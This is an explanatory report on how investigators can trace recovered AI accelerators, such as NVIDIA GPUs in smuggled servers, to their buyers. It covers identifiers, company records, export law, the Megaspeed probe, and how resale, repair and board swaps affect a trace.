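Suppose a recovered server has eight GPUs whose serial numbers lead only to a defunct builder. One of its network cards is newer than the rest of the machine, and the card's maker has a record of sending it to a data centre operator in Malaysia as a warranty replacement. The operator was using the card, and probably the server, at that time. It may have bought the server new or second-hand, but investigators can now ask it where the server came from.

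A part may never have belonged to the server's first buyer. A smuggler might fit used drives to make a server saleable, and those drives would lead to a company that never owned the GPUs. Production dates can rule out some false leads, since a drive made in 2026 cannot have been in a server when it was first sold in 2024. The evidence is better when parts from different suppliers lead to the same company. If the transceivers, a replacement power supply and extra memory all went to one operator, it is hard to explain how they ended up in the same server unless that operator once had it.

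## Who holds the records that link an identifier to a buyer?

No single company normally has a record of an accelerator's whole path from the wafer to the data centre. The foundry's files cover wafers, the server builder's cover servers, and the distributor's cover deliveries. An investigator has to match records across these companies, each of which may use its own numbers.

### How one number leads to the next

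At most stages of production, a company takes in a part under one identifier and ships its product under another. A trace can continue only if the company recorded the two identifiers together. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body for American chipmakers, describes this link as "a bridge from incoming materials to outgoing materials".

The die in the earlier example came from lot N7K2Q4, wafer 12, column 5, row 7. Here it goes into package P381, then module M5520 and finally server S907 (all invented numbers). The chipmaker is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to make them, as NVIDIA does.

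| Company | What it receives | What it sends on | Whom its records can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | An order for a design | Wafer 12 of lot N7K2Q4 | The chipmaker |
| Packaging company | Wafer 12 | Package P381 | The chipmaker |
| Module maker | Package P381 | Module M5520 | The chipmaker |
| Chipmaker | Module M5520 | Module M5520 | A server builder |
| Server builder | Module M5520 | Server S907 | A distributor |
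| Distributor | Server S907 | Server S907 | A reseller or an end user |
| End user | Server S907 | Nothing, or a used server | Any later buyer |

Any of these companies' records may fail to link one identifier to the next. For example, the packaging company may have logged only that dies from lot N7K2Q4 went into a certain batch. The die's stored code then leads to that batch, which may contain thousands of packages, but not to P381.

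The module maker may scan the finished module but not the package on it, leaving the two unlinked in its records. The chipmaker can link them when it tests the module, because the test software can read both the board's serial number and the GPU's own identifiers and save them as a pair.

The server builder needs an as-built record, which lists the modules installed in each server, to trace module M5520 to server S907. Without one, it may know only that it bought 5,000 modules in a certain quarter and shipped 625 servers.

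Distributors mostly handle sealed boxes. A warehouse worker might scan each server's serial number from its carton, scan one label for a whole pallet, or just count the boxes. If a distributor received 40 identical servers, sold them to three customers and recorded only quantities, its files can narrow the search to those three customers but can't show which one got the server with serial number S907.

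The link between an identifier and a buyer can also be lost inside one company. Factory software usually organises its data by lot and serial number, while accounting software uses order and invoice numbers. Unless someone scans the serial numbers as each order ships, the company will have no record connecting the two databases.

### Why a chipmaker may not know who uses its chips

Chipmakers track wafer positions to find the causes of faults, which doesn't require knowing who owns the GPUs. A company can therefore have excellent production records but poor records of where its products ended up.

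Resellers also have a commercial reason not to tell a supplier who their customers are, because the supplier could then sell to those customers directly.

When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, on 3 December 2026, he said that NVIDIA sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' parts and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he blamed this many-layered supply chain for smuggling.

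This fairly describes how NVIDIA sells most of its modules, but NVIDIA could find out more by requiring server builders to report the serial number and customer for every machine they sell. Car companies already get similar information from their suppliers, and NVIDIA has more bargaining power than most.

NVIDIA collects some information about buyers before a sale. Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), describes a global team that evaluates potential sales, carries out due diligence and looks for warning signs. The team's files may name the intended end user, but they record what somebody said would happen to the hardware, and an investigator needs to know where each unit actually went.

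The named buyer may also be an intermediary. Tim Teter, NVIDIA's general counsel, told congressional investigators that Chinese companies had asked NVIDIA to use two other firms as facilitators for sales of H200 GPUs to China. The source is *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If the invoice names a facilitator, a trace will end with that firm unless the seller also recorded the intended user.

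### Warranty and repair files

Warranty records can identify a user who does not appear in the manufacturer's sales records. Server makers generally tie warranties and support contracts to serial numbers because they have to check whether a broken machine still qualifies for repair. The customer who reports a fault gives a name, a contact and a delivery address for the replacement part, and that address is probably near the server.

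If the distributor that bought S907 has closed and its sales record is missing, the server builder's record of a later repair could still help investigators trace the device.

A support request can be useful even if the maker refused it. If someone in a country where the maker never sold a product asks for help with it, the support desk may have the serial number, the date and an email address.

A careful smuggler won't ask the manufacturer for help, and independent repair shops can replace many parts without telling it. Someone who does request a repair may be a later owner, so an investigator still has to ask where that person got the server.

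### Customs and export files

Export paperwork usually describes goods by class. Exporters file a declaration with the government for most commercial shipments from the United States above a set value, and for shipments that need a licence. The declaration lists the exporter, the recipient, a product code, the quantity and the value. It also gives the recipient's type, and "reseller" is one of the options.

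US rules require exporters of used cars to enter each vehicle's identification number, but they have had no similar requirement for an accelerator's serial number, so customs officers can't search their database for M5520. They can search for shipments by product, company and month. The exporter may have listed the serial numbers on a shipment's invoice or packing list.

This search works only if the goods were described honestly. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that US prosecutors have described relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia in alleged smuggling schemes. A server declared as ordinary computer equipment would not turn up in a search for AI accelerators.

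Many servers never enter the United States. A company can make the chip in Taiwan, assemble the server elsewhere in Asia and ship it directly to a customer in a third country. US export controls may still apply, but the exporting and importing countries hold the customs records. The Semiconductor Industry Association says a chip can cross up to seven borders during manufacturing alone.

Licence applications are usually better evidence than customs declarations because they name the end user. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department has said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need licences, with an exception for some companies based in the United States. The government should then have records of more sales, although these will still show the declared destination.

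The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of commercial technology, have required companies to keep the relevant records for only five years. The period starts at the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction.

A company that exported a server in May 2024 and heard nothing more about it could delete the file in May 2029, when the five-year retention period ends. The period would restart if the company learned that the server had been diverted. Under the UN standard for small arms, records should be kept for at least 20 years. Five years is short for hardware that may still be useful after that, and investigators who recover an older accelerator may find that the manufacturer has kept its production data but discarded its export documents.

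### What did NVIDIA know about Megaspeed's purchases?

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how the US government uses these records. A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026) gives the main dates. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, US export agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, an inspection to see whether goods are where they should be and whether the declared user has them.

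The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The joint statement contains no finding that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Huang testified that he had not believed it was doing so.

The request for "direct or indirect" sales requires two different searches. NVIDIA can find direct sales in its own invoices. To find indirect sales, it needs to know which server builders and distributors supplied Megaspeed, and how many NVIDIA GPUs were in the servers they supplied. It may have some of this information from its sales staff and partners, but other companies hold the complete records.

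According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), another summary by the Republican majority, Huang did not recall or know how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or what checks NVIDIA had made. NVIDIA may still have these records, since a chief executive may never have read them, and this account comes from lawmakers who were criticising him.

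Teter's interview is more informative because he was responsible for export compliance. He indicated that NVIDIA might not have told its original equipment manufacturers, the companies that build and sell servers with its GPUs, about a block on sales to companies in the network of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. If it didn't, a server builder could have kept supplying those companies while NVIDIA's files showed that sales had stopped, and an investigator who asked only NVIDIA would have missed those sales.

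The accounts also differ on when NVIDIA blocked Megaspeed. According to the committee's summary, Teter ordered the block in October 2025, but the Justice Department dates it to June. An NVIDIA spokesperson quoted in Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, also gave June. Teter may have been describing a later measure, or one of the dates may be wrong. The dated entries in NVIDIA's order system would resolve the discrepancy.

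*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China. In 2025 he had said that there was no evidence of any diversion. His general belief doesn't identify which chips reached China, and NVIDIA could search its records for their buyers only if it had a list of serial numbers.

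### Checks after delivery

NVIDIA says it visits customers' sites to check that products remain where the rules permit, and calls these visits "post-shipment verifications". A visit can create a new record that links a device to a place and a holder on a certain date. How useful the record is for a trace depends on what the inspector writes down, and NVIDIA's announcement gives no details of the method.

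As with enrolment in Fleet Intelligence, the inspector needs a list of the serial numbers of the GPUs NVIDIA sold, because a count alone isn't enough to detect substitutes.

The inspector doesn't have to find every unit. Suppose that a customer bought 1,000 GPUs and has diverted 50. The inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the sales list and asks to see those GPUs. The chance that all 60 are still there is

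$$\frac{950}{1000} \times \frac{949}{999} \times \dots \times \frac{891}{941} \approx 0.04$$

so the inspector has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. With 20 serial numbers, the chance would be about 64%. The sales list has to be complete, and the inspector must choose the numbers, because a customer who chose them would naturally offer GPUs that it still had.

Tracing also depends on what a company does when it cannot locate chips. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would fill about six eight-GPU servers. The explanation may be innocent, but a company can record the missing serial numbers while it waits for one. Then, if any of those GPUs turned up later, investigators would at least know who had failed to account for them.

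Large sites make thorough checks slow. EconoTimes mentions an inspection that involved 2,107 servers in one of the US cases. At one minute per server, an inspector would need about 35 hours to scan the chassis labels alone. Reading the GPU serial numbers through the management controllers would be faster, but the holder may be able to change those values.

### The case for shared traceability

Separate databases make a trace slower and less likely to succeed. Suppose a trace has to pass through four companies, each can produce the right entry 90% of the time, and their failures are independent. The trace then succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If each company improves to 95%, that rises to about 81%. An investigator can sometimes get around a missing entry by tracing another part.

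A search of sales records for one company's name could also miss purchases by its subsidiaries. Megaspeed, for example, had a subsidiary called Speedmatrix, which NVIDIA also blocked, according to the committee's summary of Teter's interview. Semiconductor Engineering reports that SEMI has started a project to agree on common identifiers for businesses as well as chips. If a distributor's invoices used such an identifier, a search could find related companies too.

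Supporters of shared traceability also expect it to reduce counterfeiting. Daniel DiMase, who runs Aerocyonics, told Semiconductor Engineering that published estimates put losses from counterfeit chips at $7 billion to $10 billion a year. He estimates that the full cost, including delays and retesting, is about ten times as high. Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions named closed company databases, the cost of connecting them and inconsistent regulation as the main obstacles to shared traceability, and said shared governance could reduce them.

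The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a framework under which companies would create linked records as a product moves through the supply chain, and authorised users could find and read them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, raised several objections in its October 2025 comments.

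One objection is cost. The association says that the number of chip products is growing and that tracking them would involve an immense volume of data, which companies would have to store securely. It warns that new requirements would raise its members' costs while some foreign competitors receive government support. It gives no dollar estimate, so the burden is hard to compare with the benefits. The burden would probably be much smaller for AI accelerators than for all chips, because there are far fewer of them and each is worth thousands of dollars.

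The association also worries about confidentiality. A chipmaker's customer may also be its competitor, and its distributor may also work for a competitor. If the shared data revealed who helped design a chip, a customer could try to hire those engineers and build a replacement. The association points out that the Commerce Department dropped a similar reporting requirement from its rule on connected vehicles after companies objected.

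Tracing a device to a buyer requires much less information than this. It requires the identifier a company received, the identifier it shipped, the date and the recipient, but not the names of designers or material suppliers. But customer lists are also sensitive, and the association warns that someone could run bulk searches to map a company's sales and customers.

The association's own proposal might meet an investigator's needs quite well. It wants a shared system that would store only links to data, while each company kept the data itself. The system would limit who can search, how often and for what. An investigator could enter one serial number and learn which companies to ask, without seeing anyone's full sales history. Some gun manufacturers already give the American tracing centre this kind of limited access.

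The association also says that NIST's draft leaves out fabless companies, contract manufacturers and distributors. This is a serious gap for AI hardware, since NVIDIA is fabless and many of its products reach users through other sellers. A system built around a chip factory that sells directly to an equipment maker would miss the handovers where a trace is most likely to fail.

The harder disagreement is over whether companies should be required to take part. The association wants any system to be voluntary, whereas the law requires American gun dealers to keep records. It would also let each company keep its records of how it splits or modifies goods in-house. Honest companies could still consult them when an investigator asks, but a distributor that profits from smuggling has no reason to join, so a voluntary system would lack its records.

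### Would the Chip Security Act create a register?

Some members of Congress want the government to require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a group of representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and supporters want Congress to enact it through the annual defence bill.

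As Cotton introduced it, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The techniques need only be "feasible and appropriate", so a maker might use software and the security functions already in its chips instead of adding a tracking circuit. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former physicist who supports such a requirement, has argued that much of the technology is already built into NVIDIA's chips.

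Exporters would also have to tell the government if they received credible information that a chip had moved to another place, reached another user or been tampered with. Such a report would be valuable for tracing the chip, particularly if it included a serial number.

Beyond location checks, the bill as introduced would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the chips the bill covers, with the location and current end user of each. The department could also demand the information needed for that record. A later version of the bill could change or remove these powers.

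Even a register could omit the first buyer. An entry for the current end user would leave out the distributor, and an update could overwrite an earlier user unless the department kept old entries. In a smuggling case, the last declared user may well be a better lead than the first buyer, but investigators would still need the sales records to reconstruct the whole path.

NVIDIA has argued publicly that governments should not force chipmakers to build controls into their chips, because attackers could exploit the controls and customers would lose trust in American hardware. The second concern has some support, since China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American calls for tracking functions. Both arguments are weaker against a register of serial numbers and owners, because it requires no change to the chip. The objections to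 a register would be about cost and confidentiality, as in the dispute over NIST's framework.

### Who can make a company answer?

American authorities can obtain records from companies in the United States in several ways. Export control law lets the Commerce Department inspect business records and issue subpoenas (legal orders to provide documents or testimony). Federal prosecutors can obtain subpoenas through a grand jury. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* that the Justice Department has subpoenaed NVIDIA as a witness, which means that prosecutors want the company's evidence and have not charged it.

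Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, though they often start with a letter. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang that he would demand the company preserve all documents related to the inquiry (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such a demand can save files that a company would otherwise delete on schedule.

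According to Gioino, Scott also ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on NVIDIA, Megaspeed and the server builder Supermicro. Scott asked for a list of the department's "is informed" letters, which it sends to tell a company that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer. The dates of these letters show when the government formally notified a seller about a buyer, but the letters can't identify a device.

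A foreign police force can't issue an American subpoena itself, but it can ask NVIDIA for help, and the company may answer voluntarily. If the company refuses, or if the police need evidence for a trial, they normally send a request through their own government under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and the US Justice Department then obtains the records. A US federal law also lets American courts order companies to provide evidence for foreign or international tribunals, including for some criminal investigations before charges are filed.

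UN investigators who monitor sanctions or arms embargoes can ask governments and companies for information, but they usually cannot compel a company to answer, so they depend on the government of the country where it operates. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A request to a Chinese server builder or to Huawei could therefore fail even if the company wanted to cooperate.

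A vague request for "information about this GPU" may produce only a model number and a date of manufacture. A useful request would ask the company to do the following:

1. Preserve all records about the device, including any that it is about to delete.
2. Match every identifier on the device, in its raw form, to the company's production and sales records.
3. Name the party that received the device, the delivery address and the intended end user, with dates.
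4. Provide the invoice, packing list and export documents.
5. Search for warranty claims, repairs and support requests under any of the same numbers.
6. State which identifier the device had when it left, so that the next company can find it.

The investigator may have to repeat this in several countries, and formal requests often take months. Suppose a trace runs from NVIDIA in the United States to a server builder in Taiwan and then to a distributor in Singapore. If each request takes eight months, the distributor won't receive a request until 16 months after the trace began. The police should therefore ask likely distributors at the start of the trace to preserve their records.

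## Which identifiers survive resale and repair?

Company records describe a device as it was when it shipped. By the time police recover it, it may have had several owners and repairs, and some of its parts may have come from other machines. Each identifier belongs to one part, so an investigator has to work out which parts are original.

### The trade in used accelerators

On 17 July 2026 Compute Exchange, a marketplace for computing capacity, opened a service for used and refurbished data centre GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that customers have asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. The figures come from the company and count requests, so completed sales may be far fewer.

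In October 2026 the vendor Core 4 Solutions listed a computing cluster on eBay for $59.7 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, the cluster has 300 racks with 9,600 A100s, enough for 1,200 eight-GPU servers. The asking price is about $50,000 for every eight GPUs, including the other equipment.

High prices in China are a reason to move such hardware there. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. If those servers have eight GPUs each, a smuggler who bought at the eBay price could make up to $32,000 per server before other costs.

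Chinese data centres sell used GPUs as well. Tom's Hardware's 2025 report *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* describes operators with too few customers selling idle cards for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (about $2,700 to $5,500). The cards had 48 gigabytes of memory, twice what NVIDIA installs in that model, so someone had already rebuilt them.

Many older GPUs stay where they are. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. By then, nine years after the first A100s went into service, a seller could legally have deleted the export records.

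### How often do parts change?

About a dozen Chinese firms were repairing advanced NVIDIA GPUs in July 2025, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg. Two unnamed firms in Shenzhen said they mostly fixed H100s. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and the other could handle up to 200, which would total 8,400 a year at full capacity. Their services include finding faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

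NVIDIA cannot legally service restricted products in China, so it should have no record of these repairs. Industry sources told Reuters that elsewhere it usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. They also said that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Many first repairs will therefore come after the warranty has ended, when the owner has less reason to contact NVIDIA.

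McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, gives a failure rate of roughly 9% a year for data centre GPUs, which she traces to Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 model. If every failure led to a replacement and failures were independent, the chance that an eight-GPU server still had all its original GPUs after three years would be

$$0.91^{8 \times 3} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10%. On average, six of the eight would be original. Technicians can fix some failures without replacing anything, so the true chance is probably higher. If only a third of failures led to a replacement, it would be about 48%. Even then, roughly half of three-year-old servers would contain at least one GPU that the manufacturer's as-built record doesn't list.

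### What survives each event

The table covers one GPU package from its first sale onward. For each identifier, it shows how a single event affects an investigator's chance of tracing the package to its first buyer. "Misleads" means that the identifier is still readable but leads to a different device or a later transaction.

The "new board" column applies when the maker moves a working GPU package to a new board and puts it back in the same server. The "workshop" column applies when an independent workshop moves the package to another board, which then goes into a different server.

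| Identifier | Sale of the whole server | Move to another server | New board under warranty | Firmware rewrite | Workshop moves the package | No power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mark | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Usually survives | Survives |
| Electronic chip ID and memory stack IDs | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| GPU UUID | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Survives | Probably survives | Lost |
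| Device certificate | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Usually survives | Probably survives | Lost |
| Serial number on the module's label | Survives | Survives | Misleads | Survives | Misleads or lost | Survives |
| Serial number in the module's memory | Survives | Survives | Misleads | Usually survives | Misleads or lost | Lost |
| Model name that software displays | Survives | Survives | Survives | Can mislead | Can mislead | Lost |
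| Serial number on the chassis label | Survives | Misleads | Survives | Survives | Misleads | Survives |
| System serial number in the server's memory | Survives | Misleads | Survives | Usually survives | Misleads | Lost |

The identifiers in the first four rows belong, or probably belong, to the package, so they generally last as long as it does. The serial numbers are easier to read and more likely to appear on an invoice, but they belong to parts that a technician can replace.

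People can also deliberately remove or alter labels and surface marks. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes an RTX 3080 Ti package relabelled as an RTX 4090. An impossible value can expose a fake, such as the 2030 production dates on a card's plastic "die" that Nasir (2026) reports in *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*.

### Moves between servers

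Selling a complete server changes none of its hardware identifiers. The investigator can still lose some evidence, because sellers often wipe or remove the drives, which may have held logs listing each GPU's UUID alongside the server's name. Routine maintenance can also remove these logs. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual*, for example, has instructions for replacing the boot drives.

When somebody moves a module to another server, the module's serial number still leads to the right sale, but the serial number on the chassis leads to the first buyer of the other server. The mismatch is easy to overlook because both numbers are genuine and undamaged.

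The serial number of the baseboard under the modules may also fail to identify the first buyer after a repair. Lenovo's *Install the H100 GPU baseboard* covers replacing either one GPU or the whole baseboard. NVIDIA sells the eight-GPU unit as a single product, so its invoice may list only the baseboard's serial number. If a technician later fits the eight original modules to a new baseboard, the new baseboard's number will lead to the sale of a spare part. To find the original sale, NVIDIA would have to know which modules were on the old baseboard.

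### New serial numbers on old dies

Replacing a board can give an old die a new serial number. If a maker moves a working package from 2023 to a new board in 2026, the label and the board's memory will both have the 2026 number, so comparing them won't reveal the change. A search of the sales records for that number might find nothing, or only a repair order.

The maker can still trace the device to its first sale if the repair order lists both serial numbers. It can also look up the die's electronic chip ID or the GPU's UUID in its original production records, find the serial number paired with it in 2023, and search for that sale. This is a reason to send the maker every identifier, even when the serial number looks valid.

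Management software can make a board's serial number look like the GPU chip's. NVIDIA's sample Redfish record for a GPU module has separate entries for the GPU and the board under it, and only the GPU's entry has a serial number. That number belongs to the board, so replacing the board would presumably change it.

If NVIDIA replaces the whole module, the new GPU's serial number should lead to a warranty record that names whoever received the replacement. That GPU may never have had a first buyer in the ordinary sense, because NVIDIA supplied it without selling it.

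The faulty GPU module normally goes back to the maker, which may repair it and send it to another customer as a replacement. Its serial number is then linked to two customers. A sales record might show that a cloud company bought the module in 2023, while a warranty record shows that a university received it in 2025. If the module disappears in 2026, the university is the better lead, but a search that stops at the first sale will find only the cloud company.

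### Packages on workshop boards

Workshops in China have moved GPU packages to new boards on a large scale. The best-documented cases involve GeForce gaming cards, not data centre modules:

- In late 2023, a visitor to a Chinese factory saw workers take the GPUs and memory chips off RTX 4090 cards and fit them to boards with a cooler better suited to servers. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* adds that the factories sold the bare old boards second-hand.
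- One factory reportedly converted more than 4,000 cards in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*.
- In 2025, a video showed technicians doing the same with the newer RTX 5090, as TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* reports.
- In October 2026, another leaked video led to an estimate of thousands of RTX 5090 conversions a day. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), which summarises the original story, cautions that the estimate rests on leaked footage.

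The last figure is the weakest, because a video of one production line can't establish how many others exist. Even 2,000 cards a day would be 60,000 a month, or the output of 15 factories like the one in the 2023 report. That isn't impossible, and Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) suggests that conversions may be one reason the card has become hard to buy.

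There is less evidence about data centre GPUs. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet GamersNexus, found repair shops in China that salvaged chips from the dead boards of export-controlled GPUs. Some gaming cards are export-controlled too, so this doesn't establish that the shops salvaged H100 packages. Some shops plausibly do, since firms in Shenzhen already repair H100 boards. An H100's memory is inside the package, so the memory stack IDs would move with the package, whereas a gaming card has separate memory chips that a workshop can replace.

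GamersNexus also interviewed a Chinese national in the United States who bought graphics cards, removed the GPUs and shipped them to companies in China. Customs officers who opened such a parcel would find GPUs without their boards, and so without the board serial numbers. They would have to rely on the marks on the GPU packages or ask the maker to read the dies.

A converted gaming card is especially hard to trace from its board, because the labels of the original manufacturer, often a company such as Palit or Asus, stay on the discarded board. Software may not help either. A participant in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, checked published nvidia-smi output and found that GeForce boards always gave the serial number as "N/A". If this informal survey is right, the UUID is the main identifier that ordinary software can still read, and few sales records are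 likely to include it.

The discarded boards can also cause false matches. If a repairer fits another GPU to one of them, the board's label will lead to the original card's first buyer, even though that card's GPU is now somewhere else.

Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes a repair that produced this kind of mismatch. The repairer moved the working GPU and its memory from a ruined RTX 4080 Super board to a board from an ordinary RTX 4080, and had to replace the chip that held the board's firmware. The finished card worked as a 4080 Super, but any serial number on its board belonged to the 4080.

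### A used chip with a new history

Moving a GPU package to another board also separates it from the record of its running time, because NVIDIA's counter of driver time is almost certainly on the board. A three-year-old GPU on a nearly new board could therefore show only a few weeks of use. With an old donor board, the counter might show two years of another GPU's use, and an investigator who relied on it would rule out the wrong sales. The counter can help date a sale only if the board and package have always been together, which the maker may be able to confirm by matching the serial number with the UUID.

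*Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) describes a counter that would avoid this problem. The chip would record its own running time in unerasable memory on the die, so the total would move with the package. The paper also discusses a sensor that estimates use from how a circuit slows as it ages. Both would have to be designed into the chip before production.

These proposals were meant to expose used chips sold as new. According to Guin and colleagues, used chips sold as new and chips with altered markings together made up more than 80% of the counterfeit parts reported at the time. An invoice that describes a GPU as new is therefore weak evidence that the seller was its first owner.

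### Rewritten firmware

Ordinary firmware updates do little harm to a trace, because they should not change the board's serial number or the die's own codes. NVIDIA's manual refers to the version of the InfoROM image "flashed on the board", so NVIDIA can evidently rewrite that memory too. A properly designed update would keep the serial number stored there, but an investigator should still compare it with the label.

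The model name is less reliable. In the RTX 4080 Super repair, the GPU didn't work until it had firmware for the right model. A card with modified firmware may display the name of a different product. The device certificate should survive an ordinary firmware update if the maker derived its key from firmware that never changes.

Technicians who replace a system board have to restore the server's serial number, as Lenovo's *System board replacement* instructs. If they forget, management software may show a blank or whatever number the spare board already had, and the chassis label is then the better source.

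### Devices that no longer power on

Of the identifiers in the table, an investigator without special equipment can read only labels and package marks from a dead device. "Lost" in the last column means that ordinary software can no longer read the identifier. The stored value may still exist. Even if the GPU is beyond repair, a laboratory might be able to power the board's small memory chip separately and read the serial number from it.

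A dead GPU is easier to identify if its server still works, because the management controller may have the module's serial number in its inventory. According to NVIDIA's guide, however, some servers have no such controller, and some controllers can't list GPU serial numbers. Moving the module to a server known to work is also worth trying, because the fault may be in the old server's power supply or baseboard.

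A dead package on a workshop board is the hardest device to trace, because the board's label is missing or misleading and nobody can read the chip ID or UUID electronically. The package mark is then the best remaining identifier, if it includes a unit code.

### When the identifier outlasts the record

The module's serial number still leads to the first buyer after five resales, because the maker linked the number to that buyer when it sold the device, and later sales don't change that link. However, the maker may never learn of the resales, so its records may not show who owned the device afterward.

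If one operator originally bought all 9,600 GPUs in the cluster on eBay, their serial numbers should all lead to that company. Suppose the vendor sells them to 40 buyers, one of those buyers sells 80 to a trader, and police find eight of those in another country two years later. The trace correctly identifies the original operator, which may have followed every rule. Investigators then have to trace the later sales. The operator can name the vendor, but the vendor can identify the right buyer only if it recorded which serial numbers each buyer received. If it sold the GPUs by the rack and kept no list, all 40 buyers remain possible.

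Some resales leave useful records. A company that retires servers often wants a certificate that its drives were wiped or destroyed, which usually lists serial numbers. A marketplace that matches buyers with sellers, as Compute Exchange does, should know both parties. Repairers have invoices and delivery addresses. These records are scattered across companies that the manufacturer may have no contact with, so an investigator usually has to learn who handled the device before asking for them.

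Later records may also use a different identifier from the one in the original sale record. A repairer may have logged a new board's serial number, while the manufacturer's invoice lists the old board's. Both records would be correct, but a search for either number would find only one of them. The GPU's UUID could connect the two if both companies had saved it, and saving it takes no extra equipment when the GPU is running for a test.

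## How far would a trace of a recovered device get?

Investigators already trace electronic parts from recovered equipment, mostly weapons, to their buyers. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has done this with chips from missiles and drones used against Ukraine. Much of its method would work on an AI server.

### How weapons investigators trace a part

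Conflict Armament Research (CAR) teams photograph a weapon and its components where they find them, copy the markings and enter everything in a database. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) puts the total at well over 12,000 components since February 2022. *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (CAR, 2024) reports more than 290 foreign parts in a single missile that struck Kharkiv.

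The investigators then send the manufacturer a trace request. Damien Spleeters of CAR, quoted in WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*, says the request contains all the markings, photographs and background the team has gathered, and the company has 28 days to answer. CAR then summarises the answer in writing and gives the company another 28 days to correct it. Some companies name their distributors only if CAR keeps the names private, and CAR accepts this.

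In one published case, CAR examined the navigation systems of three North Korean missiles, one used against Ukraine in March 2024 and two in September. It identified two components from the same European company. The company had legally exported both to a distributor in Hong Kong about a month after making them, one in 2017 and the other in 2021. For the March missile, CAR traced the component as far as three wholesalers in China, the distributor's reported customers. One had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009. Another was also a customer for the component in the September missiles.

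The trace therefore ended at a list of three buyers. The trade shows and the second match give investigators more reason to look at two of them, but neither fact proves who supplied North Korea.

Many traces end sooner. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports that CAR sent 3,087 requests between 2015 and 2019 and received 1,238 answers, or 40%. Most answers contained useful information, and about a quarter of those led to another party further along the chain. In 30% of attempted traces the records were unavailable, for example because they had been destroyed or the company that held them no longer existed.

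At that rate, a trace that needed two answers in a row would get both only 16% of the time, if the answers were independent. Police with subpoenas should do much better than a private organisation that can only ask.

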